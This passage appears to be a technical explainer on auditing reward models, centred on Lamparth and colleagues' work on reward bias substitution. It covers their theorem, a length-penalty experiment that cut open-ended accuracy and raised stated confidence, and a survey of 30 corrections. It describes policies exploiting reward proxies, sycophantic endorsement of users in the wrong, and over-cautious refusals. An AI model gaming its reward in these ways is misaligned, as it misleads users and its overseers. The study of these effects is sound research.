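An auditor can approximate the optimised policy by reweighting responses from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues did this to check whether their results depended on best-of-n sampling. They took 8,192 responses to each prompt, weighted each response in proportion to e^(r/β), and computed the gold score and the KL divergence from the weighted responses. The gold score's peak grew with the number of comparisons in the same way as it had with best-of-n sampling. An auditor could use the same weights to calculate each feature's average and refit the curves, without training a policy.

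The method fails when most of the total weight is on a few responses. In the length-and-lists example, 8,192 weighted responses are about as informative as 1,300 unweighted ones when β = 1, but only about as informative as five when β = 0.5.

Best-of-n sampling is an alternative, and Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for it:

shift in the average of g = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

where U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. Because U depends only on the ranking, the reward's scale does not matter. In the example, picking the best of 64 responses would lengthen the average response by about 2.2 standard deviations and raise list use by about 1.9, nearly the same ratio as 1.3 to 1.1.

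### Bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues argue that after developers correct a reward for one unwanted feature, the policy may exploit a correlated feature instead. They call this reward bias substitution.

The starting point is linear reliance, a feature's coefficient in a linear regression of the score on all the listed features over the audit distribution. In an additive model with straight-line curves, this is the feature's partial slope. The basic correction subtracts the feature times its coefficient from the score. If the auditor then repeats the regression on the same responses, that feature's coefficient is always exactly zero and the others are unchanged, so the correction passes this check regardless of what the policy does later.

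Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two optimised policies, one for the original reward and one for the corrected reward:

| True reward | No other unwanted feature shifts | Another unwanted feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add another type for corrections whose outcome depends on which audit distribution developers used to calculate them. This can happen with a curved reward, but not with one that is exactly linear in the listed features, because regression on a linear reward finds the same coefficients for any set of responses. In their example, the reward includes the square of the targeted feature, and shifting that feature's average in the audit set changes the sign of its coefficient. The same procedure then produces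 harmful substitution instead of a contaminated success.

### The theorem

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish among success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. They do this by constructing four cases in which the audit is identical but the outcomes differ.

Call the three features in the construction length, confidence and correctness. The true reward is correctness alone, the learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit set the features are independent and normally distributed. The four cases differ only in how length correlates with the other two features among the starting policy's responses. With β = 1, the correction has these effects:

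| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the audit responses are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them is also the same, including ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed responses and linear reliance. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response or adds more test cases to the audit set.

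"Substitution" is a poor name for what happens in this construction. Confidence is unwanted here, and it falls in the second and third rows because the policy no longer gains confidence as a side effect of length. The classification counts a shift in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead, and the proof would still work.

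A second theorem shows that an auditor can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the average true reward and the average of every listed unwanted feature under both optimised policies. This follows almost directly, since those averages define the outcome types. In practice, it is difficult to get a trustworthy measure of true reward and an agreed list of unwanted features. Even with both, as Lamparth and colleagues say, the result rules out substitution only among the features on the list.

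Scores on fixed responses can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with outcome quality of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different outcomes.

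### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of response. They ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA), where the policy also stated how confident it was. The AUC in the table measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

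| Penalty | Length in tokens | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 204 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The larger penalty shortened responses as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy. But the policy answered far fewer open-ended questions correctly and became more confident. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must have caused both. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length.

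The loss of accuracy is the more important finding. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with lower accuracy accounting for 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence for 0.04. The size of the loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the shift, or whether the policy had started to refuse more questions. The experiment also used only one reward model and one starting policy.

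An audit might have predicted the rise in confidence from the covariance between length and confidence in the starting policy's responses. Under light optimisation, subtracting λ points per unit of length changes the shift in any other feature by −λ × Cov(length, feature) / β. The penalty should therefore raise confidence if longer responses tend to be less confident, which is plausible because hedging adds words. Lamparth and colleagues do not report this covariance, but measuring it would require only responses from the starting policy, ideally to factual questions like those in the test.

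They did measure a similar relationship for sycophancy, in 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. By the same formula, a length penalty should make such endorsements more common. The training experiment, however, measured a different kind of sycophancy: how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The penalty did not significantly change that rate, but this result does not show whether the formula's prediction about endorsements is correct.

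The replacement feature can also vary between experiments. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who used the same form of length penalty with other models and found that the remaining exploitation was over-cautious refusals. That evidence consists of examples, with no measured comparison to a policy trained without the penalty.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues looked for the necessary measurements in 30 published works on correcting preference learning, including several of the length corrections described earlier. None reported enough to establish success as they define it:

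- In five, true reward fell in at least one setting.
- Twelve reported an improvement in the trained policy but did not measure shifts across a stated list of other unwanted features.
- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's true reward.

No work in the survey measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses, although this was the feature that shifted in their own experiment.

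Lamparth and colleagues ran their own best-of-64 tests of two of the five works with a loss, post-hoc reward calibration and mechanistic reward shaping. On AlpacaEval, calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate of the selected responses for two of five reward models, raised it for two and made no clear difference for one. These changes were all under two percentage points. Mechanistic reward shaping raised the win rate for four models and lowered it for one.

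The survey shows that researchers have not ruled out substitution, which is much weaker than showing that it happened. A correction that improves the policy but slightly shifts one other unwanted feature would count as a contaminated success, though many developers would accept it.

### Audits that only describe

The theorem is about certifying corrections, so it does not apply to purely descriptive claims from an auditor who fits curves without correcting anything. For example, a report that the surrogate reproduces 60% of the within-prompt variation on a certain set of responses can be confirmed on other responses from the same source. The auditor can also test directly whether padding an answer raises its reward model score by editing responses.

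The same limitation applies when the auditor predicts what a policy will do. In the theorem's construction, the audit's length curve always has a slope of 1. But the shift in length after training on the original reward is 1 plus the correlation of length with confidence and the correlation of length with correctness, both measured among the starting policy's responses. This shift is 0.5 in the first row of the table and 1.7 in the third. If both correlations were −0.6, it would be −0.2. The policy would then write shorter answers even though the length curve slopes upwards, because it would gain more from the confidence and correctness that accompany short answers than it would lose from the shorter length.

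All these cases depend on a mismatch between the audit responses and the starting policy's responses, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that their proof needs it. If the audit responses come from the starting policy and the auditor knows β, reweighting can estimate the shifts, except where the optimised policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes. A public set of responses from many language models may be convenient for describing a reward model, but responses from the policy developers plan to train are much better for predicting how that policy will change.

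The prediction must also be specific to that policy. A team training a different policy on the same reward model would need its own responses and covariances, even if the reward model relies on each feature just as much as before.

### Repeating the audit during training

Because the responses change as the policy trains, the auditor should repeat the audit along the way:

1. Sample many responses per prompt from the starting policy, fit the curves and calculate each feature's within-prompt covariance with the reward.
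2. Select the best of 4, 16 and 64 responses, and check whether the features shift in the predicted proportions. A feature that shifts much more than expected needs a closer look before training starts.
3. Run a short training job and save checkpoints. At each one, sample new responses to the same prompts, measure the features and refit the curves.
4. Have people, or a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria, rate the quality of the responses at each checkpoint.

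Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend testing partial corrections to the reward. If subtracting half the length term improves the policy but subtracting all of it makes the policy worse, the full correction was too large. If subtracting any fraction makes the policy worse, the correction may be removing something people value. They also advise reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction, since a change in scale can look like a change in quality.

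Refitting curves on best-of-n winners can distort them, because the auditor has selected those responses by score. Suppose the score is length plus an unlisted feature, and the two are independent with equal spread. Among all responses, the length slope is correctly 1. Among winners from groups of 64, it is about a third, even though the reward model is unchanged, because a short response had to score high on the unlisted feature to win. The selection would not matter if the listed features explained the score completely, but no realistic list does. Winners are therefore more useful for seeing which features shift than for refitting curves.

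New responses from a checkpoint avoid this hard cut-off, although training has still favoured high scores. In the normally distributed example, the optimised policy shifts the averages but not the correlations, so the slopes stay the same. With real responses, a curve could change between checkpoints either because the feature covers a new range or because its relationship with something unlisted has changed. Editing a sample of the checkpoint's responses can distinguish the two.

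At later checkpoints, the auditor can still apply the original curves to the new responses and compare the predicted rise in score with the actual rise on the same prompts. Suppose the average score has risen by 3 typical gaps since the start of training, and the original curves account for 1.2. The remaining 1.8 comes from unlisted features, interactions, or curves that no longer hold in the new range. To find out which, the auditor can start by reading the responses whose scores exceed the prediction by the most.
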